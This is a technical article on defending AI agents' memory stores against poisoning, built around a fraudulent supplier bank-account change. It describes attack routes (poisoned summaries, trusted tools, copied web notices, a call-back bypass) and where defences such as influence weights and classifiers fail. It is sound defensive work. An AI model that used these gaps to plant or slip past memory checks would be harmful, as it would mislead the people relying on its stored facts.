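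The knowledge base should label material when it arrives, before any model rewrites it, and keep the label in a record that the writer can't edit. Louck tested this arrangement with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. TMA-NM kept the origin of each memory in a separate record that the software could only add to. Attacks succeeded in half of the episodes without protection, but none of the 96 succeeded with the separate record, no matter how Mem0 had reworded the memories.

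In both PPMF and TMA-NM, a tool's output takes the lowest trust tier among its inputs. Text that an invoice scanner reads from an outside invoice therefore counts as external, even if the company wrote the scanner. When a label is missing, PPMF treats the source as unknown, so a broken connection to the mail system causes delays instead of false trust.

Even perfect labels don't show what is missing. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that checking origin alone doesn't reveal when one of the user's messages has been left out. For example, a manager might approve the new account and then write "wait, I want to call them first". If the store loses her second message, it still holds a correctly labelled approval.

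### What signatures add

A cryptographic signature lets the company check which registered writer created an entry and whether it was changed later. In MemLineage, each person, agent or tool signs its entries with its own key, and a log keeps a trace of every entry, including deleted ones. Someone who breaks into the database without the right key can't relabel an external claim as user-confirmed without being detected.

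Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack with scripted inputs. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which an outsider without a registered key inserted entries. They failed when poisoned entries arrived through an approved route and when the agent summarised untrusted material. In both cases the agent's signature was valid because the agent had written the entry.

MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. It gives every possible influence a weight between 0 and 1, ignores those at or below a cut-off, and gives the new entry the lowest trust label among the rest. This stopped all three attacks in scripted tests, which used no live model. In a small live test with GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, an unsafe action occurred in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

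The weights are a weak point. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, an influence weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth rewrite it is about 0.22, so a cut-off of 0.3 would lose the connection to the original email. If no weight passes the cut-off, MemLineage labels the entry as trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk and say that a company can switch the default to untrusted, though this causes more false alarms.

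Louck tested both defaults in a mock version of this kind of system. Changing the default from trusted to untrusted cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero. It also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear, and 74% of attacks through trusted tools still succeeded.

A simpler choice is to count everything the model had in view when it wrote the entry as a source. This includes every influence the system has recorded, but it brings back a smaller version of the problem in Biba's model, where an agent's trust level drops when it reads less trusted material. A note written from the contract is labeled external if the email was also open. The company can accept this for account numbers, because they rarely change and someone can check the contract directly.

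### Why an authentic sender can still be wrong

Even if the email about the new bank passes every technical check and came from the supplier's mail system, the account details may be wrong. An intruder may be using a supplier employee's mailbox, a dishonest employee may have put in a personal account, or an honest one may have mistyped a digit. Authentication would give the same result in all three cases because it only shows which system the message came from. Ouyang and Hou make the same distinction for tools, whose output can be authentic and still contain an attacker's text.

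Louck therefore requires either support from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of the exact action before a value from outside can drive an important action. An internal register and a confirmation from the bank would count as two independent sources, but two copies of the same web page would not. If the company requires three sources instead of two, more genuine changes will need a person's approval.

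Agreement between sources is useful only if they can be wrong independently of each other. *PerMIT* (2026) proposes a scheme in which users endorse shared memories, and it requires more endorsements than the number of identities an attacker is likely to control. The paper notes that honest people can still endorse something false. In the purchasing company example, the supplier's accounts clerk might mistype the new number in a template that produces both the email and the next invoice. Both documents would then be genuine and show the same wrong number.

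## Deciding whether to accept, hold or quarantine a change

The write gate combines the company's existing judgements of how critical a fact is and how far to trust the source of a proposed change. The table below splits critical facts by whether the company can undo an error. Errors in the discount rate are reversible, but errors in the bank account, payment approver, delivery address and phone number used for checks are hard to undo.

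| Source tier | Untagged fact | Critical, error reversible | Critical, error hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Hold | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| External | Accept | Hold unless two independent trusted sources agree | Hold |
| Trusted tool | Accept | Hold unless a second independent trusted source agrees | Hold |
| User history | Accept | Hold unless a second independent trusted source agrees | Hold |
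| User-confirmed | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The system tier is absent because the platform's own settings never supply supplier details. A critical change of unknown origin goes to quarantine because a reviewer would have no sender to call and no document to check. If the label is missing only because of a technical fault, the software should recover the label and resubmit the change.

The same rule in pseudocode is short:

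```
decide(change):
    tier  = lowest tier among the change's sources
    group = UNTAGGED, REVERSIBLE or LASTING, from the list of fields

    if a recorded confirmation covers this fact and this exact value:
        accept
    else if tier is UNKNOWN:
        hold if group is UNTAGGED, otherwise quarantine
    else if group is UNTAGGED:
        accept
    else if group is REVERSIBLE
            and at least 2 independent trusted sources give this value:
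        accept
    else:
        hold
```

The email about the supplier's new bank is external and concerns a fact where errors persist, so the code reaches its final line and holds the change. If a finance clerk later confirms account 4471, the gate runs again and accepts the change. If someone has changed a digit of the account number in the meantime, the confirmation no longer matches and the change stays on hold. Deletions, end dates and renamings go through the same code.

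The gate runs in the platform, outside the model, and is fast. A comparable check by Louck took 1.3 microseconds per decision, while asking a model to judge the content took about two seconds.

Every write has to pass through the gate. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against checking only what users type and forgetting tool outputs, messages between agents and the summaries that memory software makes of its own entries. (AWS uses "quarantine" for a queue of ambiguous inputs that people review, which is closer to a hold as defined here.)

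A trained model could make these decisions instead, but the results so far are too weak for account numbers. In *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called MemTact to choose between adding a claim, revising an old record, ignoring the claim, rejecting it and deferring it. On 542 test cases, MemTact left the memory exactly right 66.4% of the time, and 25.3% of the records it newly accepted or revised should not have been accepted. For five other methods, that share was between 28.4% and 34.3%. All of them used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

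Whoever makes the decision, it is useful to distinguish rejecting a claim from deferring it. Both leave the accepted facts alone, but only deferring keeps the new claim available while someone looks for more evidence. *AgentMemGate* (2026) notes that two earlier write filters, MemRouter and ConsistencyGate, cannot defer. With such a filter, the purchasing company would have to accept the new account number at once or lose what may be a true notice.

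### What readers see during a hold

While a change is pending, the knowledge base can show people and programs the old value alone, the old value with a warning, or both values.

It is best to show only the old value of the phone number that the company uses for verification calls. If the file also showed a proposed new number, a clerk in a hurry might call that one, and a fraudster might answer.

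While a change to the bank account or delivery address is pending, the knowledge base should keep providing the old value, with a warning. The payment software reads the old account number and a flag marking the pending change, and it can postpone a payment that isn't due yet. The flag shouldn't stop every payment, because then anyone who can send an email could keep the supplier from getting paid. Only the reviewers see the proposed number.

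A person can make use of both values for the discount rate. For example, a buyer planning an order can work out the price at the confirmed 10% and the proposed 18% and ask the supplier which applies, and a mistake at this stage does little harm.

Showing both values to a language model is riskier. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), agents using Mem0 answered 70% of questions correctly when they retrieved only the factual evidence, but only 36% when they also retrieved a memory that conflicted with it. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" generally made results worse, with average drops of 9.9% to 27.7% across four memory setups.

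In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave agents an old policy that permitted something harmful and the new policy that forbade it. The text didn't indicate which was current. The agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because they still couldn't tell which fact was superseded. When the store withheld the old policy, none of the 1,620 trials ended in the harmful action.

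These experiments concern outdated facts, whereas a held change may never become true, but in both cases the agent has to choose between two conflicting statements. Labeling the held change "unconfirmed" might help, though Kwon's tests of an "unverified" tag give little reason to rely on a label. The store should therefore make the choice itself and send the purchasing agent only the value in force.

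*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for software agents. The filter withholds memories that are expired, superseded or awaiting review. The paper's experiment can't show whether this helps, because the measured rate of harmful memories was zero in every condition.

### Keeping versions

When the gate accepts a change, it should add a new version of the fact and leave the old one in the record. The supplier's account might then have this history:

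| Version | Account ending | Source | Status during the hold | Status after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2208 | Finance, last year | In force | Superseded |
| 2 | 4471 | Email | Held | In force |

If 4471 later turns out to be fraudulent, the company adds a third version that restores 2208. If the company also records which version each payment used, it can list every payment that went to the wrong account. The history also helps with the discount rate, because the gate has to compare each proposed rate with the last one a person confirmed.

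Overwriting destroys this information. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a product called Memobase that keeps only current values in a user's profile and deletes the original messages after processing them. Nobody can then trace a fact to its source or reread a message that the software misunderstood. Zhu and Wu built a competing system, but their objection is sound for any fact a company may have to defend to an auditor.

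According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), append-only memory "rots" as duplicates, stale advice and contradictions build up and start to appear in search results. The store therefore needs to keep every version but return only the one in force.

Many products don't do this reliably. Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems, and in two of them a search could return both the old policy and its replacement. Both systems ranked the old policy first in every scenario. One of them, Mem0, returned the old policy only when the researchers switched on an option to include expired entries. Switching it on changed the agent from safe to unsafe in 39 of 81 matched comparisons, and never from unsafe to safe.

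The systems also often failed to detect policy changes. When the researchers supplied the two policies as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old one as revoked in four of nine scenarios and Zep did so in six. The other three never did. Zep didn't expose the mark to applications, so they couldn't filter on it.

Guessing which of two conflicting facts is older is dangerous. An early version of the researchers' own remedy relied on the order of search results. On a store without dates or status marks, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The write gate should therefore set each version's number and status itself when the decision is made.

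### MemSentry's weighted score

Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, replace the table with a score. Their software checks each proposed memory before storage and accepts it, sends it to review (a hold) or quarantines it. The score starts from four quantities:

- *Source trust*, T, is 1 for a verified insider, 0.5 for a verified outsider or an unverified insider, and 0 for an unverified outsider.
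- *Semantic risk*, r, depends on what kind of statement the text appears to be. A preference scores 0.05, an operational fact 0.10, an attempt to override a policy 0.80 and a claim of authority 0.90.
- *Affected components*, A, is the share of the system that the change could affect, directly or through dependencies. It is close to reach, except that it also counts the changed component itself.
- *Access risk*, X, is the share of those affected components that the requester has no permission to change, with important components counting for more.

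MemSentry then estimates the damage, D, that the change would do to the system's security:

D = r × p × (1 − T) × A × (1 + X)

Here p is 0.3 for a temporary change, 0.6 for one with a set end date and 1 for a permanent one. (Changes that strengthen security have a negative r and a separate formula.) The overall risk score is:

R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30r + 0.20X + 0.15 × min(5D, 1) + 0.10A

The software quarantines a change if R is at least 0.70 or T is 0. It accepts a change automatically only if R is at most 0.30, T is above 0.50, X is below 0.30, r is at most 0.30 and the category is harmless. Otherwise harmless changes to the most important components go to review, as do most of the remaining changes.

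The supplier's email could instead come from a verified outside address. MemSentry has no category for bank details, so this example assumes its classifier treats the new number as an operational fact. The change is permanent, affects 20% of the system and concerns records the supplier has no permission to edit. D is then 0.10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 2, or 0.02.

Suppose a verified finance clerk with full permissions writes, "Stop holding bank changes from this supplier." This is a policy override with an r of 0.80. Because T is 1, D is 0.

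| Part of the score | Weight | Supplier's email | Clerk's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the source, 1 − T | 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.125 | 0 → 0 |
| Semantic risk, r | 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.030 | 0.80 → 0.240 |
| Access risk, X | 0.20 | 1 → 0.200 | 0 → 0 |
| Estimated damage, min(5D, 1) | 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.015 | 0 → 0 |
| Affected components, A | 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.020 | 0.20 → 0.020 |
| Total, R | | 0.390 | 0.260 |

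Both changes go to review, for different reasons. The supplier's score is above 0.30, and its trust of 0.5 would have ruled out automatic acceptance anyway. The clerk's score is low enough for automatic acceptance, but the change exceeds the separate limit on semantic risk. The clerk's request gets the lower score even though it is much more dangerous, since it would remove the protection from every later change of account.

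MemSentry can never quarantine a verified insider's change. In the formula, the distrust and damage terms are both zero for a fully trusted insider. Even if the other three quantities take their maximum value of 1, the score is only 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, below the quarantine threshold of 0.70. Roy and Basu intend dangerous insider changes to go to review, which is reasonable because a reviewer can ask the employee about them.

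The plan depends on the classifier detecting dangerous changes. Roy and Basu ran all 1,000 of their test scenarios as if they came from one trusted insider, and varied how much of the system that person could change. When the insider had full permissions, the version with the best classifier still sent a person 91% of the changes that needed review. A version with a different classifier, SetFit, sent 2.7%. The classifiers had trained on 700 of these scenarios, so the 91% is probably higher than it would be on new ones.

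### The test on 1,000 scenarios

GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, which included 400 changes to accept, 300 to review and 300 attacks to quarantine. Roy and Basu trained their classifiers on 700 of these scenarios and tested them on the remaining 300. The best one combined Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, with a simple statistical classifier. MemSentry used it to make the right decision in 91.7% of the test cases, and in 72.2% of those that needed review.

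The published scores imply that, of the 90 test changes that needed review, MemSentry sent 65 to a person, quarantined 14 and accepted 11, or about one in eight. Those 11 are the most serious errors because they went straight into memory without review.

MemSentry detected 100% of the external attacks with each of the four classifiers, but this result follows from the quarantine rule and doesn't measure the classifiers' accuracy. The dataset has only two kinds of source, verified insiders and unverified outsiders. MemSentry can't quarantine the insiders' changes and always quarantines the outsiders', so a classifier that chose categories at random would also have scored 100%. In the purchasing example, if the supplier's email came from an unverified address, its score would rise to only 0.53, but the rule would still quarantine it.

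The test shows little about how this rule affects honest outsiders. With its best classifier, MemSentry accepted all 120 harmless changes in the test, so none of them can have come from an unverified outsider. In the purchasing company example, a small supplier with a badly configured mail system might send a true notice of its new account. MemSentry would quarantine the notice, and the company would keep paying the old account until somebody released the notice or the supplier complained.

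Verification helps the supplier only a little, because a verified outsider has a trust value of exactly 0.5 and automatic acceptance requires more than 0.5. Even new opening hours would wait for a person. Most of the agent's 2,000 daily changes come from outside the company, and MemSentry would put nearly all of them into review or quarantine. The decision table instead accepts the unimportant ones and holds the critical ones where a reviewer will see them.

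Roy and Basu also wrote ten pairs of nearly identical requests that call for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asks the system to remember a new importance rating for a server, once with the owner's approval attached and once without it. No classifier got both requests right in more than three of the ten pairs. With the classifier that did best on the main test, MemSentry sent 19 of the 20 requests to review and got no pair right. With SetFit, it accepted 19 of the 20. A gate shouldn't need to infer approval from a request's wording, because the platform can check for a confirmation record.

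### Corroboration in place of a person

For some facts, agreement between sources can replace a reviewer. Pandey (2026), in *Before It Persists*, applies this idea to agents that read web pages, images and long conversations. The system, SAGE-Mem, separates *evidence*, which is what the agent has observed, from *belief*, which is what it treats as established. The design has three parts:

1. A gate decides which observations may enter memory as evidence.
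2. A second gate promotes evidence to belief only if it has enough support, the support is independent and nothing conflicts with it.
3. A retrieval step checks where each memory came from before the agent may reason from it.

In a test that planted false content in long conversations, SAGE-Mem let 0.4% of the planted items into memory, while a comparison system that filtered only at retrieval let in all of them. The share of retrievals containing planted content fell from 15.8% to zero in the test, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%.

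SAGE-Mem also did worse than the retrieval filter at completing ordinary tasks during attacks. At a cautious setting reported in the abstract of *Before It Persists*, it scored 0.460, more than a quarter below the filter's 0.642.

BrowseGuard, a version for web browsing, blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer and scored 0.155 on its tasks, close to the 0.160 it reached without attacks. Both scores are so low that there was little useful work to lose. On a wider set of five attacks, an extended version cut the share of planted items entering memory from 25.5% to 3.7%, but planted content still appeared in 36.9% of retrievals. According to the project page, the score for ordinary tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.095.

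The purchasing company can rely on corroboration to confirm a change to the discount rate. If the legal department's contract register and the supplier's authenticated price feed both show 18%, the gate can accept the change without a reviewer. An error would cost the company money for a while, but it could recover the money.

SAGE-Mem would never promote a new bank account number, however, because it promotes only evidence that conflicts with nothing, and a new number always conflicts with the old one. The company could relax this rule and require only that sources agree on the new number, but the result would then depend entirely on whether the sources are independent.

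### Two web pages with the same false notice

Suppose someone posts a false notice of the supplier's new account on a trade directory, and a second directory copies it. The agent finds the same account number on two sites, but the second site adds no evidence because it is wrong whenever the first one is. If each site is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%. It would be 1% if their errors were independent.

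Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated a larger version of this problem, with up to 50 false claims against four true ones from trusted sources. A memory that followed the majority kept the true answer against three false claims but always switched to the false one against ten. A memory that judged reliability by how confident the text sounded switched after a single false claim. Singh's method, which limits each claim's reliability based on its source, never switched when the false claims came from a source with a reliability of 0.2.

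Singh found that the protection failed once the source's reliability was above about 0.55. This is because, when two values compete, a claim with reliability q multiplies the odds in favour of its value by q/(1 − q). At 0.5 this factor is 1, so repeating the claim has no effect, and below 0.5 each repetition counts against its value. At 0.55 the factor is only about 1.22, but 50 repetitions multiply the odds by about 23,000. Four trusted claims with a reliability of 0.9 multiply the odds in favour of the other value by only 6,561, so the repeated claims outweigh them.

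The multiplication counts every claim as new evidence, which is wrong for copies. Singh's limit avoids the damage by reducing trust in the whole source, but average accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a source with a reliability of 0.3.

Both directories are external, so under the decision table they don't count as trusted sources, no matter how many others copy them. But trusted sources can also share an origin, for example when the contract register and the order system both import their discount rates from one spreadsheet.

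Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separately run organisations or systems, and share no upstream data. In a test where an attacker controlled two trusted sources from the same domain, 67% of attacks succeeded against a rule requiring any two sources. A rule that also checked for a shared domain stopped all of these attacks. When the two compromised sources were independent, 67% of attacks succeeded against either rule, and requiring a third source stopped them.

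The gate therefore needs a list of where each trusted source gets its data, and should count sources with a common origin once. If a source's origin is unknown, the gate shouldn't count it towards the required two. *MemShield*, a defence against coordinated poisoning, checks for entries that share a writer, arrive in a burst or were written in overlapping contexts. These signs can reveal undeclared copying, but a patient attacker can spread the entries over several weeks and accounts.

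Louck suggests requiring two sources for routine, reversible actions, and a person's approval of the exact action for the most serious ones. It is unclear how often two independent sources exist in practice. A new bank account will often lack them, because the supplier's own documents tend to share one origin and the company's register still holds the old number. The table therefore marks these changes to be held for a person even when several documents agree.

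## Running the human confirmation

A held change to the supplier's bank account has to reach someone who can find out whether the supplier really has a new bank. The company keeps a list of the people who may confirm each kind of critical fact, and the platform checks every reviewer's login against it. For bank accounts, the list might name three finance clerks and their manager. The procedure has five steps:

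1. The gate holds the change and builds a request from the platform's own records.
2. A person on the list opens the request and reads the original message.
3. That person checks the change through a channel that the message did not supply.
4. The reviewer records one of three results: the supplier confirmed the change, the supplier denied it, or nobody could be reached.
5. The gate runs again and accepts the change only if the supplier confirmed it.

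Nobody who can confirm a supplier's new bank account should also be able to release payments to it. The Washington State Auditor's Office warns in *Are your ACH internal controls strong enough to protect you from fraudsters?* (2022) that an employee with the right access can swap a supplier's account for a personal one in a few keystrokes. Some employees switch the number back and forth in case someone is watching. If the company separates the two jobs, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice to divert a payment this way.

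### A bad request and a good one

Suppose the agent writes the request itself, and the clerk sees this:

> Supplier 318 has updated its payment details under the signed contract. This looks like a routine change. The supplier's accounts team can answer questions on the number in its email. Would you like to approve it now or be reminded later?

The clerk can't compare the account numbers because neither is shown. Mentioning the contract makes the number look better supported than it is, since it came only from the email. The suggested phone call would go to whoever wrote that email. The clerk also has no way to refuse.

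A better request for the same change looks like this (a real one would show both account numbers in full):

| Field | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Fact | Bank account of supplier 318, tagged critical |
| Value in force | Account ending 2208, confirmed by finance last year |
| Proposed value | Account ending 4471, at a different bank |
| Original source | Email from an outside address, received Tuesday at 09:14, external tier, with a link to the unaltered message |
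| What depends on it | All payments and payment notices to this supplier; next payment of $18,400 due on Friday |
| Recent contact changes | None in the past 12 months |
| How to check | Call the supplier's accounts office on the number in the supplier file. Don't use any number, link or reply address from the email. |
| Possible results | Supplier confirmed; supplier denied; could not reach anyone |

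Ordinary code fills in every field from stored records, so a persuasive email can't influence the wording. The link to the original lets the clerk see any doubts that a summary left out. The size and date of the next payment help the clerk decide which request to handle first.

The record of the decision should let an auditor repeat the check, so it needs the reviewer's name, the time, both account numbers, the number the clerk dialled, the person who answered and the result. AWS recommends storing the agent's ID, the session ID, a timestamp and the source with each memory write that goes to a person, which lets an investigator find other claims from the same session. The company should also keep a copy of the request as the clerk saw it. If account 4471 turns out to be fraudulent, the copy will show whether the clerk ignored a warning or never received one. The same log should include refusals,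 because a fraudster turned away by one clerk may try another the following week.

### Registry lock

An out-of-band check means contacting the supposed source through a channel that the person proposing the change doesn't control. The internet's domain name system has a formal version of this check. A domain name such as example.com depends on name servers, the machines that browsers and mail programs consult to find the site or mailbox behind the name. Anyone who can change a company's name servers can redirect its visitors and email, much as changing its account number would redirect its payments.

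Verisign runs the central registry for domain names ending in .com, .net, .cc and .name. Owners buy these names through companies called registrars. Normally a registrar's software can send a change to the registry, which makes it automatically. With registry lock, an authorised person at the registrar must first ask Verisign to unlock the name. Verisign then phones that person, who must give their individual security phrase before Verisign unlocks it. An intruder who has only broken into the registrar's systems can't change the name, even if they submit an unlock request, because they can't take the confirmation call.

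According to Verisign, the lock has three settings, which block deletion, transfer to another registrar, and updates, including name server changes. If only updates were locked, someone could still delete the domain name or transfer it.

The lock was meant to prevent accidents as well as fraud. Verisign's *Registry Lock Service* (2009), its request to the body that oversees domain names, explained that registrars wanted to protect their customers' most valuable names from accidental changes and deletions. A phone call also helps catch software errors, because the person who answers will know that nobody asked for the change.

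Few companies use the lock, even among the largest. CSC's *Domain Security Report 2026* (2026) puts 2025 adoption at 24% of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's biggest public companies. Adoption was 53% among those whose registrars specialise in corporate customers, more than six times the rate among those with consumer registrars. CSC sells domain security, so it has an interest in making the gap look alarming, but it gives a plausible explanation that most consumer registrars lack the resources to support the lock.

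Verisign's registry lock covers only the domain endings that Verisign runs, though some other registries have their own locks. Name servers have their own records, which need separate locks, so the owner of example.com needs three locks if the domain uses two name servers under .com. Verisign can't lock a name server under an ending it doesn't run. The phone call goes to the registrar, not the domain's owner, so if someone has fooled the registrar into believing that the owner wants the change, the authorised person will give the right phrase in good faith.

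### Calling the supplier back

The equivalent for payments is a call-back. Before changing a supplier's bank details, a clerk phones the supplier on a number the company already had. The League of Minnesota Cities, in *Don't fall prey to Electronic Funds Transfer (EFT) fraud*, calls this the most important protocol a city can adopt. The clerk has to place the call because an incoming call proves little. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller, in *Personally VERIFY vendor invoices and change requests before processing*, tells state employees not to rely solely on texts, emails or calls, since criminals can fake all of them.

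Call-backs are meant to prevent large losses. US victims of business email compromise, fraud that works through hacked or imitated business email, filed 24,768 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of about $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Wire transfers and ACH payments, which move money directly between US bank accounts, made up 86% of the transactions that victims reported. In 2024, victims filed 21,442 complaints and lost close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). These totals include frauds other than changes to supplier accounts, and they don't measure how much call-backs save.

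A call-back works only if the phone number belongs to the right person. *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (2020), an earlier article from the Washington auditor, describes how criminals got around a call-back at a large government agency. They broke into a supplier's email account and asked the agency to update the supplier's contact details, without mentioning money. The agency checked by writing to the email address it had on file, and the criminals, who were reading that mailbox, confirmed the change. They then asked the agency to change the supplier's bank account. The agency followed its rules and called the number in its system, which was now the criminals' number.

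The auditor recommends a second form of approval for every contact change that arrives by email, and a log of such changes. When a request for a new bank account arrives, staff check the log. If the contact details changed recently, they confirm the request through several other routes, such as finding a number on the supplier's website or speaking to a different person there. In the good request above, the line on recent contact changes serves the same purpose as this log. It has to cover a long period because fraudsters may wait months between the contact change and the bank account request, according to the auditor's 2022 article. A safer rule is to call the last number that someone confirmed independently, even if the file now holds a newer one.

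The clerk should ask open questions. Asking "Have you changed your bank?" and then "Please read me the new account number" is better than reading the number out and asking whether it is right, because a busy person may agree without listening. Having the supplier read out the number also catches a typing error in the supplier's email, provided the person reads from a bank document and not from the same email.

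Banks can add a check that depends on neither the email nor the phone. The Baltimore Banner reported that the city paid a fraudster who had posed as one of its regular contractors. The fraudster had supplied all the documents required for a change of account, and the city's employees had broken no policy. The receiving bank flagged the payment because the account holder's name didn't match the contractor's. The purchasing company could ask its own bank whether it can compare the names before any money moves. The Washington auditor points out that a receiving bank has no obligation to return an ACH payment, so the company can't count on getting the money back later.

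Even when the procedure is sound, someone may deceive a reviewer into giving a real confirmation.

### When two people should confirm

One careful call is usually enough to confirm a change of delivery address. Two people should confirm a change when a single deceived or dishonest reviewer could cause a loss the company can't recover. This rule covers new bank accounts, payment approvers and call-back numbers. It also covers changes to the gate itself, such as the list of reviewers or a source's trust tier.

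Hospitals have long used this kind of rule, and many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second nurse. The review reports that these "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

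Lack of time is part of the reason. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". Some nurses thought it pointless for familiar drugs, and one said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In a simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

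A second person may still be useful. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most of the studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent. The problem may be how people carry out the double-checking rule.

In the purchasing company, a second check is primed if the manager opens the request, sees "confirmed by phone, J. Clark" and clicks the same button. If the clerk called a number a fraudster had planted, the manager's approval adds no protection. To make the second check independent, the software can hide the clerk's result and leave the new account number blank on the manager's form. The manager calls the supplier on a number from the signed contract, asks for a different person, and types in the account number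 that person reads out. The gate accepts the change only if the manager's entry, the clerk's entry and the held value all match.

This takes twice the work and annoys suppliers, who have to answer the same question twice. A company that can't do this for every new account could require it only for payments above a certain size, or when contact details have changed recently.

### Whether reviewers read what they approve

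Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each prompt covers a single action, such as running a command. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session.

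The testers were working on someone else's project, in an environment where little could go wrong, so they may have been less careful than a clerk with real money at stake. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. That comparison doesn't carry over to bank accounts, because software can recognise a dangerous command from its text, but a fraudulent account number looks like any other. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

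Doctors show a similar pattern with drug alerts, which hospital software displays when a prescription might conflict with an allergy or another drug. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts in 2020 (6,551 of 7,098). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter.

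But many of the overrides are reasonable. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that reviewers who checked the medical records judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. (The study deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may be higher.) In the Saudi hospital, doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would follow the alert's recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). Those doctors had apparently read the alert and meant to act on it, unless they picked the reason automatically.

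An approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches false changes. Suppose 1,000 proposed changes include 30 false ones. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, but so does a reviewer who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one false change.

The company can tell these reviewers apart with other data:

| What the company measures | If most proposals are good | If reviewers approve out of habit |
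|---|---|---|
| Fresh checks on a random sample of approved changes | Errors are rarer than among all proposals | Errors are about as common as among all proposals |
| Fresh checks on refused changes | Most were false | Most were true |
| Phone logs | A call precedes each approval | Approvals arrive within seconds, without a call |
| Results by position in the queue | Reviewers catch errors at a steady rate | They catch fewer as the session goes on |

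Whoever makes the fresh checks shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided. Fraud is rare, so a random sample may teach the company nothing about how reviewers handle it. If one approved bank change in 200 is fraudulent, a sample of 100 will probably contain none. Planted test items avoid this problem, and the phone log provides useful information from the first day.

The same people can be attentive when the question deserves it. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the single permissions. Some of that gap may exist because plans are more open to disagreement than commands, but it still suggests asking for fewer and weightier decisions. A form that the clerk can't complete without making a call should also work better than a button, since the clerk can't complete it just by clicking through quickly.

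### Reviewing the whole store before release

Instead of confirming changes one at a time, a company could let the agent fill its memory freely, have people check the whole memory, and then lock it. Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *VerificAgent*, tried this at Microsoft with agents that operate Word, Excel and PowerPoint by looking at the screen and clicking. The method has three stages:

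- Experts write some starting notes, and the agent adds lessons of its own while it attempts practice tasks.
- People correct or delete the false entries, with software highlighting phrases that are likely to be wrong.
- The developers freeze the memory, and the agent uses it for real work without adding to it.

OpenAI's computer-use model completed 25% of 36 PowerPoint tasks without notes, 47.2% with the unreviewed notes and about 52% with the reviewed notes. Most of the improvement came from having notes at all. The review added about two completed tasks, which is too few to show how much the fact-checking helped.

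The review did more against planted instructions. The researchers gave the agent 60 harmful instructions, one at a time, and counted those that ended up in memory. Automatic filters stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13. With only 13 cases, reviewers could still miss up to a fifth of such entries. The published examples were also easy to spot. One was a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files, which a reviewer can recognize as bad advice just by reading it.

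In an internal test on ten memories, reviewing a memory of 50 entries took about 7 minutes with the highlighting software and about 60 minutes with a spreadsheet. Seven minutes is 8.4 seconds per entry, which may be enough to judge whether a PowerPoint shortcut exists but is too short to call a supplier. The comparison also doesn't include how many errors reviewers missed, and highlighting could draw attention away from a false entry that the software classifies as harmless.

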